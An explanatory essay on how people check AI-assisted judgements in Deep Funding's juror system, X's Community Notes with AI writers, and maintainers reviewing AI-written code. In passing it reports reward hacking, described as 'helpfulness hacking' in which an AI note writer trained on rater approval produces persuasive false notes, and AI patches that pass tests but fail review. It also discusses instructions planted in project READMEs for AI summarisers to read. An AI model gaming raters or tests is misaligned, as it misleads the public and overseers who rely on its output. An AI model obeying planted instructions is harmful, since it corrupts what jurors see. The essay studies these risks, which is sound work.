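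Yeung and colleagues expect the market to correct jurors' errors as well as extend their judgements. Let *w* be a project's true share and *b* the jurors' average bias. A trader who knows the bias will buy until the price reaches *w* + *b*, because that is what the claim pays on average. They argue that traders who can't predict the bias will aim for *w*, so the organisers should choose the jurors late or keep their names secret during trading. The argument depends on traders not knowing the direction of the bias, and it is hard to test because nobody can measure *w*.

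Traders bet more than $10,000 in a trial market on the pilot's answers. The operators report in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* that, of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. This shows that some traders could predict jurors well enough to earn money.

The second round, part of the 24th grants round of the funding platform Gitcoin, has $350,000 to distribute among 98 repositories and the software they rely on. If the market gives a repository 10%, it is allotted $35,000. A separate market estimates the repository's "originality", the share of credit due to its own work. If that is 80%, the repository keeps $28,000, and another market divides the remaining $7,000 among its dependencies.

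A committee of three reviews the jurors' answers before they are used in the settlement and accepts only those with strong reasons. The operators acknowledge that this committee holds significant power. Gitcoin's *About This Round* adds that an evaluator's judgement may take precedence over the market if someone suspects manipulation or if a price is very volatile. People therefore have the final check in both cases, although the operators wanted a mechanism that didn't depend on a central committee. Devansh Mehta, one of the operators, sits on the committee and also recruited many of the jurors.

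### Verdict and the shortage of jurors

Between October and December 2025, Niemerg built Verdict, a new tool for the second round. Jurors first choose the three repositories they consider most valuable, and the tool adds seven at random, which they can swap for others. They then compare pairs and judge the originality of three projects. For each comparison, the tool shows AI-written summaries of both projects and an AI suggestion of which one wins, by what multiple, and briefly why. Jurors can skip any pair they don't feel qualified to judge.

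The summaries were the most popular feature, and several jurors said they felt more confident with them. But after about three months, only around twenty of the about fifty people who had logged in had completed the whole process. The pilot had reached 45 over a longer period, from a list of people the organisers had approached personally. Buterin reposted Verdict's launch, and it drew plenty of visitors, but most left without finishing.

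Some of this was due to the software. Logging in required a registered Ethereum name and could take ten seconds. Some jurors worried that they ought to know all 98 projects before choosing three. Niemerg nevertheless concludes that motivation was the main bottleneck. Most answers came from people the organisers knew and had messaged personally, and almost all the judgements about dependencies came from sessions in which Mehta met a maintainer (a person who looks after a project's code) in person or on a call. Those sessions produced the best data but can't easily be repeated for hundreds of projects.

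The operators counted about 200 comparisons between pairs of the 98 main repositories, so each repository appeared about four times on average. In a post in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, an entrant named David described the jurors' signal as "even sparsier and weaker" than before.

Deep Funding pays people who predict the jurors' answers well, but its operators acknowledge that the jurors themselves get nothing beyond social recognition. Niemerg proposes that, to receive funding, each of the 98 repositories must supply at least one person who completes the evaluation. This would bring in jurors who know the software well but have a stake in the result, since a maintainer who judges the originality of their own project helps decide how much money it keeps. Using maintainers' answers only for other projects would reduce this conflict of interest but lose some of their most detailed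 knowledge.

### AI suggestions in the jury's answers

Niemerg gave jurors so much help because few people know 98 projects well, and a juror who has never heard of one can only guess or skip. He also wanted the suggested multiple to give jurors a sense of scale, after someone in a pilot had answered 999. He intended the suggestion as one informed opinion for them to weigh. He invited other model builders to contribute their own, but none had done so when he wrote.

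Maintainers had the most reason to use AI help when rating dependencies. Package managers, the programs that install a project's components, pull in long chains of software that the project barely uses. An AI agent searched the code of all 98 repositories and removed most of these entries for $10 to $15. Other AI comparisons then produced a suggested share for each remaining dependency. Maintainers corrected perhaps four to seven entries in a sorted table with the shares filled in, instead of scanning seventy names and comparing them in pairs. Several noted that the AI had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case.

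However, correcting a table is different from making an independent judgement. A maintainer who leaves a number unchanged may agree with it, have no opinion, or have stopped reading, and the data look the same in each case. The effort of making corrections also discouraged annotators from making them in the experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe.

At least one proposer tried to take advantage of the shares that the jurors' software filled in for them. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas noticed that these shares came from a public file. He expected most jurors to edit only a few values, so he used the file as his strongest guide to their answers. Another proposer in the same thread trained a model to predict jurors' shares from 45 measures and found that 60% of its predictive gain came from one of them, the dependency's rank in the AI's file. That proposer described the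 model as essentially a "rank-calibrator".

These results don't prove that the jurors copied, because the AI's ranking may have been good enough that independent jurors would have matched it too. The evidence also covers only the three repositories whose juror shares the organisers had published. The jurors clearly changed some numbers, because the pre-filled shares alone left a substantial error, which Anas reduced by about 12%. For Prysm, one of the main programs for running the Ethereum network, the published shares put three dependencies at exactly 20% each, which looks more like a person's choice than a model's output.

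For comparisons between the main repositories, the influence is less visible. Niemerg used weights that Gasquez had produced to calculate a winner and a multiple for every pair. He gave these to a language model, told it to disagree less than 10% of the time, and had it write the reasons that jurors read. A juror could easily mistake these reasons for an independent assessment, when the model had mostly argued for answers it was given. Niemerg also told the model each project's rank while it wrote the project summaries, to avoid promotional language. The summaries did become more factual, but they also reflected the ranking.

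Gasquez's work also influenced other steps. The operators used the pilot's winning model to choose 80 of 201 new candidates and to set the market's opening prices. They also removed some candidates by hand. If the model undervalued some kind of project, those projects could be excluded or start with low prices. Jurors might then read suggestions with the same bias, and their answers would settle the bets. A larger jury wouldn't help, just as it didn't help with the archivists' shared summary.

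The pre-filled shares also undermine Yeung and colleagues' argument that the market will correct for jurors' bias. That argument assumes the bias is unpredictable, but anyone could download the file that Anas used. A trader who thinks the file is wrong but expects jurors to follow it should bet in line with the file.

There may be no correct share for Solidity apart from what informed people would decide on reflection, so accuracy is not the only concern. The jurors are supposed to set the target for the models. If a model has already suggested most of their answers, the jurors have less authority over that target than the mechanism formally gives them, even when the suggestions are sensible.

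The organisers could easily measure the effect of the AI's suggestion by hiding it in a random half of the comparisons and seeing whether the answers differ, or by asking jurors for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Jurors without help would probably skip more pairs, which matters when only twenty people finish. But a few dozen unaided answers would give the organisers something to compare the aided ones with.

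### Attempts at manipulation

The pilot did include a test of duplicate entries. According to judges' comments in the pilot's submission thread, a team called the Omniacs created dummy accounts, experimented with gaming the submission process, and described this in their write-up. One judge quoted the phrase "Grey hatting for good", while another thought the dummy accounts hadn't directly helped the team's score. The team received one of the five $2,000 prizes for write-ups. An episode of the podcast GreenPill (2025) also lists a "White Hat Sybil attack" in the pilot. In a Sybil attack, one person uses many accounts to pass as many people. The test concerned the contest, which the organisers no longer use to set the shares.

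No one has published a test of the danger that Buterin described in September 2025, in which a project plants instructions for an AI to read. Verdict would be an obvious place to test it, because Niemerg's summaries drew partly on each repository's README, the project's own introductory file. A hidden instruction there might change both the summary that jurors see and the lists of any proposers whose models read the same file.

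The market has its own weaknesses. A project that pushed its share from 1% to 2% would be allotted another $3,500, more than twice the $1,500 in trades that model builders had placed at the time of the operators' update. The operators reply that when a project inflates its own price, other traders can profit by betting against it. This works if such traders are watching and have enough money. In his notes on *Deep Funding*, Gasquez warns that a project might still gain by moving the price at the last minute, and that good modellers may stay away because entering early matters more than having a good model.

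The contest that accompanied the second round was also easy to overfit. Its public leaderboard scored models on the same three repositories whose shares the organisers had published. One proposer, Ash, explains in his write-up that he worked out the score was the error on those three. He studied his model's mistakes on them and used what he learned to write new prompts, which reduced his error from 0.36 to 0.075. This improvement is not evidence of how well the model would do on the other eighty repositories.

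### Whether the allocations are good

The operators planned to close the second round when Gitcoin's next grants round ends. They would then publish the jurors' answers, settle the market and finalize the allocation. As of early October 2026, no settlement or final allocation appears to have been published.

Even a completed round would not show whether the money went to the right projects. Gasquez points out that nobody has defined success or set up a process for evaluating the final shares. The formula for combining jurors' answers, which people also choose but jurors didn't vote on, can by itself change the shares a great deal. In the pilot, the organisers used a formula that gives less weight to extreme answers than squaring does. It gave 30% to the repository that holds Ethereum's improvement proposals, a share that jurors didn't find reasonable. duemelin's squared-error fit, on part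 of the jurors' data, gave the same repository 17%.

Gasquez also asks why the organisers don't pay projects directly according to the jurors' comparisons, without a market. The market is justified only if the models and traders improve on a simple average of those comparisons, or extend them reliably to projects that no juror examined. To test this, the organisers would need a new panel of jurors to judge previously unused pairs of projects without AI suggestions. They could then see whether the market's shares, the winning model's list or the simple average comes closest to the panel's answers.

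## Volunteers rating AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, has far more reviewers than Deep Funding, which struggled to find fifty jurors. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute think tank, Purnell (2026) counted about 1.4 million enrolled contributors, who supplied more than 33 million ratings in the seven months to March 2026.

An enrolled contributor can propose a note, a short correction or addition to someone else's post, usually with a source. Other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as "note not needed". X shows the note publicly beneath the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Notes that raters reject stay hidden, as do notes without enough ratings, and most notes never get enough. The volunteers are therefore a jury that makes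 the final check, and unlike the jurors in distilled human judgement, they must approve each note before the public sees it.

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built similar systems. Until September 2025, the Community Notes rules were designed for people to both write and rate the notes.

### Agreement between people who disagree

Under a simple majority vote, whichever political side had more raters could publish its own notes and bury the other side's. X instead fits a statistical model, known as the bridging algorithm, to everyone's ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core as

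*r* = *μ* + *i*_u + *i*_n + *f*_u × *f*_n

Here *r* is the rating that the model predicts user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful. The term *μ* reflects how generous raters are overall, and *i*_u how much more or less generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*_u, a number that the model estimates from past ratings, and *f*_n is the note's slant on the same scale. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The term *i*_n is the note's helpfulness, adjusted for raters' generosity and viewpoint. X shows the note if *i*_n is above a threshold.

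In practice, the viewpoint number closely follows political leaning, with negative values for raters on the left, even though the model has no data on which party a rater supports.

Suppose *μ* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.4 and all raters are equally generous, so *i*_u is zero. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Every left-leaning rater finds a note about a conservative senator helpful, and every right-leaning rater finds it unhelpful. To fit these ratings exactly, the model must satisfy 0.5 + *i*_n − *f*_n = 1 for the left and 0.5 + *i*_n + *f*_n = 0 for the right. The solution is *f*_n = −0.5 and *i*_n = 0. The note's slant therefore explains all its support, and X doesn't show the note because *i*_n is below the threshold. If ninety of its hundred raters were on the left, 90% would find it helpful, but the result would be the same because the two equations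 don't change.

Another note points out that a photograph of a flood is from a different year. On each side, 95% of raters find it helpful. This gives *f*_n = 0 and *i*_n = 0.45, so X shows the note.

This rule keeps out partisan notes but also wrongly rejects many others. Even before AI writers arrived, *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported that on 91% of the posts for which someone had proposed a note, no note gained enough support to appear.

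### The entry test and the quotas

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Developers connect their systems to an interface that supplies posts and accepts proposed notes, which raters see labelled as AI-generated. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and the results. The authors run Community Notes for the company SpaceXAI, as well as its largest AI writer, so they are reporting on their own system.

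A new AI writer must pass an automated test of its 50 most recent submissions before volunteers rate its notes. The links must work in at least 95% of the submissions, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. A small language model called ClaimOpinion then scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score higher than the weakest fifth of the notes that X has shown, and no more than 30% may score as low as the weakest twentieth.

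The test screens for broken links, abuse and opinion, but it doesn't establish whether a note is true. It also isn't very hard to pass. Of the 65 accounts that started, 13 never submitted fifty notes, and only five of the other 52 failed. Fifteen passed but never published anything for raters. The remaining 32 became active writers, and 19 were still active when the paper appeared.

The quotas are more demanding. They depend on a writer's *hit rate*:

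(helpful − not helpful) ÷ (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

If raters find 25 of a writer's 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, and leave 70 undecided, its hit rate is 20%. The calculation for the latest 14 days leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, to avoid penalizing writers for working on posts that few people see.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus unhelpful notes per day |
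|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

The last column assumes that the writer uses its full quota and keeps the same hit rate. Raising the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the quota by ten and the net yield by twenty. If raters reject three of a writer's last five notes on which they reached a verdict, its limit drops to five notes a day. If they reject eight of the last ten, it drops to two. Writers also cannot publish more than five times their recent daily average, though this particular cap is never lower than five notes.

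Under these rules, an AI writer with the same record as human writers could publish only five notes a day. Among human-written notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, X shows 10.4% and raters reject 9.0%. The hit rate, which is the share shown minus the share rejected, is therefore 1.4%.

The quotas protect raters' time by penalizing writers for bad notes. Unlike an anonymous proposer, who loses only the rejected item, an AI writer on X also loses the right to submit future notes. The penalty is weaker because the quota applies to an account and an operator may have several. Both the platform's team and an academic group have used more than one. However, each account needs a verified email address and phone number, which makes it harder to start again under a new name.

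X also limits which posts AI writers can work on. Every writer can see a feed of the roughly 430 posts a day with the most demand for notes, which users show mainly by pressing a button to request one. The largest feed has about 24,400 posts a day, including some where a single user has asked X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. To use this larger feed, a writer needs a hit rate of at least 5% and at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over 90 days.

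### The platform's own AI writer

In June 2026, the platform team's Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that X showed, but its notes received only 22% of volunteers' ratings. According to Miller and colleagues, 29% of the ratings on its notes went to notes that X eventually showed, compared with 17% for the best human writers.

The system achieves this mainly by discarding work before volunteers see it. Over four weeks, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. A model trained on past results predicted which posts would end up with a helpful note and dropped 83% of the feed. Two versions of Grok researched the rest and drafted notes on 76,787 posts. Other models then judged the drafts. The system submitted notes on only 8,981 posts, and X showed notes on 946 of them.

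Once a note is submitted, another model checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves other volunteers from spending time on a failing note.

Automated judges therefore make most of the rejections. Human raters still decide which of the remaining notes to approve, but they never see the discarded drafts, so they can't overrule the software if it wrongly rejects a useful note on an unpopular subject. A human contributor could still write a similar note.

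Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't control for operating costs or for which feeds the writers use. They also measure quality by raters' verdicts, so the 52% figure shows that the Community Writer is good at winning approval, but it doesn't measure how often the notes are accurate.

### Better ratings but fewer notes shown

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared AI and human notes on the same posts. The two MIT researchers, who had also worked with X's staff on the 2025 design paper, built an AI writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and the language model GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote the note. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 volunteers gave the AI and human notes a total of 108,169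 ratings.

Raters of every political leaning found AI notes helpful more often than human notes. On average, 80% of left-leaning raters found an AI note helpful, compared with 68% for a human note. The figures were 90% and 77% among neutral raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning ones. Yet X showed only 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones.

Most of this discrepancy comes from timing. AI writers receive a post only after users have flagged it, while people can write as soon as they see it. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes collect more ratings. The median was 51 ratings for human notes and 22 for AI notes. About 30% of the AI notes and 14% of the human notes never got ten ratings, effectively the minimum for a note to appear.

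A note with more than ten ratings can still suffer from having too few. The scoring model includes a penalty that pulls *i*_n towards zero, so that a handful of enthusiastic raters can't push a note over the threshold. In a simplified version, suppose a note's ratings exceed the model's baseline by an average of *d*, the note has *n* ratings and the penalty has strength *λ*. The score that minimises the squared errors plus *λ* × *i*_n² is

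*i*_n = *d* × *n* ÷ (*n* + *λ*)

For the note about the flood, *d* is 0.45. If *λ* is 5, the note scores 0.41 with 51 ratings and passes the threshold of 0.4. With 22 ratings, it scores 0.37 and fails, even though raters like it just as much.

Li and Bakker found that the gap disappeared among notes with at least 30 ratings. X showed 27.9% of these AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. When they compared only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the figures were 21.6% and 22.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So AI notes did about as well as human notes with similar exposure.

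The advantage of AI notes in individual ratings is also smaller than the averages suggest. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. When the ratings differed, they rated the AI note higher 54% of the time. The AI notes' advantage was greatest among politically moderate raters and shrank towards both extremes, where agreement matters most in a bridging system.

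Purnell's figures appear to contradict these results. He analysed all the notes on the platform over seven months and found that X showed AI notes twice as often as human ones.

| | Li and Bakker | Purnell |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 1,614 from one research project | 31,464 from 24 accounts |
| Human notes | 1,332 on the same posts | 392,451 on any post |
| AI notes shown | 13.07% | 18.0% |
| Human notes shown | 18.02% | 8.9% |

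The human figure differs more than the AI one. In Li and Bakker's sample, people were writing about posts that many users had already flagged, so their notes were likely to get plenty of raters. Across the whole platform, people also write about obscure posts that attract few raters. Nearly 18% of their notes say that a post is *not* misleading, which AI writers can't submit. Purnell's AI figure is higher partly because it includes stronger writers. X showed 23.5% of the notes from the most productive of these writers.

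Purnell's comparison is therefore a good measure of what each group contributes to the platform, but not of who would write the better note on a given post. He reports that raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes on which they reached a verdict and 68.5% of the human ones. That comparison excludes undecided notes, which make up most of both groups, and it doesn't match AI and human notes by post either.

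### Whether approved notes are true

Volunteers rate whether a note is helpful, and they don't have to open its sources. Purnell's cost estimates assume 1.5 minutes per rating, which is long enough to read a post and a note but probably not to check the two links in an average AI note.

Bridging catches errors that one political side would notice and object to, but it doesn't help when neither side knows the facts. If a note gives the wrong year for the opening of a dam, people on the left and right may both approve it, and their agreement will raise *i*_n just as it would for a correct note.

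Training AI writers on raters' approval makes this more worrying. Li, De and colleagues proposed such training in 2025 and called it *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. One model would learn to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The system would estimate the draft's *i*_n from those predictions and train the writer to produce drafts with higher estimates. The Community Writer already uses a version of Grok that the team trained on what people had found helpful, and another that predicts whether raters will approve a draft.

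Li and colleagues warned that a writer trained this way might become good at writing persuasive notes that seem neutral but are wrong. More capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim. They called this "helpfulness hacking". Researchers have also studied this form of gaming the check in experiments on models trained to please evaluators.

The usual performance figures might not reveal the problem. Suppose 5% of an AI writer's notes are false, and X shows 20% of the true notes but only 5% of the false ones. Then 1.3% of the notes shown are false. If training makes the false notes as persuasive as the true ones, X shows 20% of both, and the false share of shown notes rises to 5%. The share of all the writer's notes that X shows also rises, from 19.25% to 20%, which would count as an improvement under the quota system.

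There is little direct evidence on accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of the notes it examined entirely accurate, but those notes concerned Covid-19 vaccines and predated AI writers. Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026) covers all the AI writers on the platform, while Li and Bakker's study covers one.

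Raters can select "incorrect" as a reason for an unfavourable rating. Li and Bakker found that they did so in 24.0% of such ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes on the same posts, a difference that could be due to chance. Purnell's corresponding figures for the whole platform are 31.9% and 31.6%. These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary errors, but they can't rule out a problem with persuasive false notes, because raters who are fooled by a note won't mark it as incorrect.

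The cited sources give some independent evidence. Li and Bakker used published ratings of websites' factual reporting, on a scale from 0 to 5, and found that the sites cited in AI notes averaged 3.48, compared with 3.21 for human notes. The ratings covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes, and a reliable website may not support the sentence that cites it. AI notes with more links didn't seem to get better ratings from volunteers, although human notes with more links did.

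AI notes also rely on professional fact-checkers. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9% of its notes, compared with 0.7% of human notes, and Reuters in 7.7%, compared with 1.6%. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), fact-checkers said community systems could cover more claims than professionals could, but worried about uneven quality, bias and slow publication. If platforms used AI notes as a reason to stop supporting professional fact-checkers, the AI writers would eventually lose some of their best sources.

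Raters do catch some plain mistakes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes two AI notes written during Trump's second term. One said his presidency had ended in January 2021, and the other called him a private citizen. Raters didn't approve either note.

Volunteers also didn't approve a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was from October 2025. The final check kept the note from appearing under the video, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reported that the account that wrote the note, Zesty Walnut Grackle, had published 1,143 notes since September, of which 174 were rated helpful, more than any other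 contributor.

Volunteers seem better than AI writers at recognising when a correction is pointless. In Li and Bakker's study, they chose "note not needed" in 36.6% of unfavourable ratings for AI notes and 25.7% for human ones. Purnell describes a note that gave the correct origin of a meme character, although the post was a joke. The developer nathanpmyoung reported in *World's First AI Community Note* that his team's notes had drawn more than 700,000 views in three weeks. His first version had produced too many weak notes, and Purnell reports that a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric improved it.

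It is less clear that AI writers have an advantage on manipulated images and video. They label 39% of their notes as being about manipulated media, compared with 13% for people. Purnell suggests that they are naturally better at detecting it, but the high share may partly reflect what operators tell their systems to look for. Li and Bakker's AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and they say it lacked specialised detection tools.

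X could measure accuracy with a spot check. The Community Writer had notes shown on roughly 3,600 posts in June 2026. If experts who missed nothing examined a random 300 of those notes and found no false ones, X could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were false. At an hour per note, this would take 300 hours. Neither Purnell, Li and Bakker nor Miller and colleagues conducted such a check. Some of the Community Writer's automated checks do focus on evidence instead of popularity. For example, one compares screenshots of a post's images with the images on the cited pages.

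### Raters' time

AI writers can produce notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. Before the effects of AI writers were known, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, argued that they would worsen an existing bottleneck, since in some months more than 85% of notes were still waiting for ratings. It predicted that X would eventually have to let AI rate notes too.

The early figures are better than that prediction. Purnell found that AI notes needed 304 ratings for each note that X showed, while human notes needed 908. The median time from writing a note to a verdict was about six hours for both, but that median covers only notes that reached a verdict, so it doesn't show how many useful notes raters no longer get to. Volunteers also marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which Purnell estimates took them about 6,900 hours.

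The designers mainly respond by sending raters fewer weak notes, using quotas, filters and early deletion. Li and colleagues also suggest reusing an approved note when the same claim appears in another post. Each rating would then cover more posts, but a note that was right about one post may be wrong or pointless under another, so somebody would have to check that it fits.

They also suggest giving raters AI help, for instance by having one AI system attack a note and another defend it. A rater might then notice a misleading source that they would otherwise never have opened. But if thousands of raters read the same debate, their mistakes will be less independent, as with the archivists who shared a summary.

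Purnell goes further and proposes AI raters that represent different political viewpoints, with their ratings counting for less than people's. These raters might clear much of the backlog, but they would also give AI a say in which notes appear, which the designers have so far refused to do. In September 2026, a note could still appear only through contributors' ratings.

### Human writers

AI's share of the notes shown on X rose quickly. Indicator put it at 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026, and found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes shown in the first three weeks of May. Indicator argued that a project meant to bring in a broad range of voices now depended on a few hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, replied that the growing number of AI notes showed that people valued them.

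People kept writing notes as the AI share rose. Purnell found that they proposed between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month throughout his study, with the lowest figure in an incomplete March. Participation had declined before AI writers arrived, according to research reported by Indicator. Note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, though the researchers didn't establish that Grok was the cause.

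The number of human notes that X shows has probably fallen since then. Miller and colleagues report that X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer. The Community Writer alone wrote 52% of the notes shown in June. If its share was the same in September, everyone else wrote about 89 shown notes for every 100 a year earlier (0.48 × 186), and some of those 89 came from other AI writers. This estimate is rough because the Community Writer's share may have changed after June.

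Miller and colleagues describe AI-written notes as an addition to human-written ones. Among posts with a shown note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. They infer that on the 42%, people saw no need to propose an alternative. But people might have written notes on some of those posts if an AI system hadn't done so first, in which case the figure would be evidence that AI notes displace human ones. X could test this by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts for a few hours and counting how many human notes appear.

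The loss of human writers would matter even if AI notes were just as accurate. Li and colleagues argue that trust in Community Notes comes from who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. But raters can only choose among the notes that are proposed. If one company's AI writes most of them, it has great influence over which posts are corrected and how the corrections are worded, although the public can still reject them. Li and colleagues also fear that human writers would lose motivation and that AI notes would converge on a bland, inoffensive style.

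Their proposed remedies include AI assistants for human writers and rewards for AI systems that try new approaches. X is also testing collaborative notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that a language model writes the first draft of these notes when users flag a post, and human contributors take part in the drafting by rating it.

### Coordinated rating

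A group can't get a partisan note published just by recruiting more raters from its own side. Besides the bridging model, X has a filter that holds back notes with sharply polarised early ratings, even if most of those ratings are positive. The designers also publish the code and data, so outsiders can look for suspicious patterns.

These defences work less well against people who fake disagreement. The model infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a group could patiently build left-leaning rating histories on some accounts and right-leaning ones on others, then have both sets support the same note. Since notes can appear after about ten ratings, the group might not need many accounts if few other people rate the note. Purnell raises a related concern that a few AI operators, whose identities X doesn't publish, could introduce the same subtle bias into many notes that each look neutral.

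Blocking a note is easier than publishing one. In the earlier example, the flood note had 95% approval on both sides and a score of 0.45. If eleven of every hundred right-leaning raters agreed to change their rating to unhelpful, approval on the right would fall to 84% and the score to just under 0.4, so X wouldn't show the note. Bridging is designed to give each side this power, and it can't easily distinguish sincere objections from organised ones.

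Early deletion could make it even easier to block a note, because the Community Writer may withdraw one after three or four bad ratings. The deletion model counts ratings separately for three viewpoint groups, which should make it harder for one side alone to trigger a deletion. Miller and colleagues report no test of the model against coordinated raters.

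## Engineers and open-source maintainers reviewing AI-written code

Code reviewers can run the code as well as read it, whereas Community Notes raters can only read a note and its sources. Software projects therefore usually have automated checks as well as human reviewers.

### From proposed change to merge

Suppose an app miscounts emoji and a programmer writes a fix. She opens a *pull request*, a request to add her changes to the project's code. The project's servers run its tests on the changed version. A reviewer reads the changed lines, asks questions, and either approves the changes or sends them back, sometimes over several rounds. Someone with permission then *merges* the changes, making them part of the program everyone uses.

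A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes the tests for a function that extracts parts of a text. One test gives the function three emoji (a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand), requests the second character and checks that the result is the pizza. The 26 tests cover ten kinds of input. Projects also keep older tests to confirm that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

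A function could pass all 26 tests and still fail on an input that nobody thought of. Tests also can't show whether a change duplicates something elsewhere in the project, or whether the next programmer will understand it. The reviewer has to judge those things by reading the code.

At a company, the author's colleagues fix a bad change, and customers put up with it until they do. An open-source contributor can disappear the day after the merge, while the maintainer may look after the code for years, so accepting bad code hurts the maintainer far more than the contributor.

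### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

In a 2025 study, METR had an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the tests for each task, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the original programmers spent on these tasks. These are rough estimates by people who don't maintain either project, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

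METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes how open-source maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark contains 500 past problems from open-source projects and uses tests to decide whether an AI system has solved each one. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (sets of changes) for 95 of the problems, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

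The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, or about 32 of the 47. METR treated this as the acceptance rate for good patches under these conditions and divided the AI acceptance rates by it. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR reported 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would still not have been merged.

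The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%, which would give the model in the example a score of 63% at the low end of that range and 43% at the high end. Dividing by the human rate also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch by mistake. If they sometimes do, the share of good AI patches is lower than METR's figure.

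The rejected human patches were not necessarily mistakes. Projects raise their standards over time, and the maintainers were working without their usual automatic checks. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches. When METR counted every patch that reached that 80% mark as a pass, the AI scores were still only about half of what the tests implied, so fussiness probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

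Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting AI patches that had passed the tests: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written by the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 4 Opus got only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, where the older model's would have failed the tests.

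That kind of fault is often easy to fix. Human contributors usually get comments and a second attempt, while the agents in this study had one attempt and no feedback. METR doesn't claim that AI systems can't write acceptable code, and the newest model it tested dates from the second half of 2025, so current systems may well do better. Still, people in the study who knew a project found faults in code that had passed the project's tests, including code that didn't work.

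### Tests that reject correct code

Automated judges also make the opposite mistake. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them.

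In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. In one case, the original change fixed three bugs and its tests covered all three, but the benchmark's description covered only one.

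METR's figure seems to conflict with this. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 AI patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected patch on only one problem. But OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests should be common. OpenAI also counted problems whose tests *could* reject a correct solution, while METR counted patches that a maintainer would have merged. METR's count therefore leaves out patches that faced an unfair test but were also wrong.

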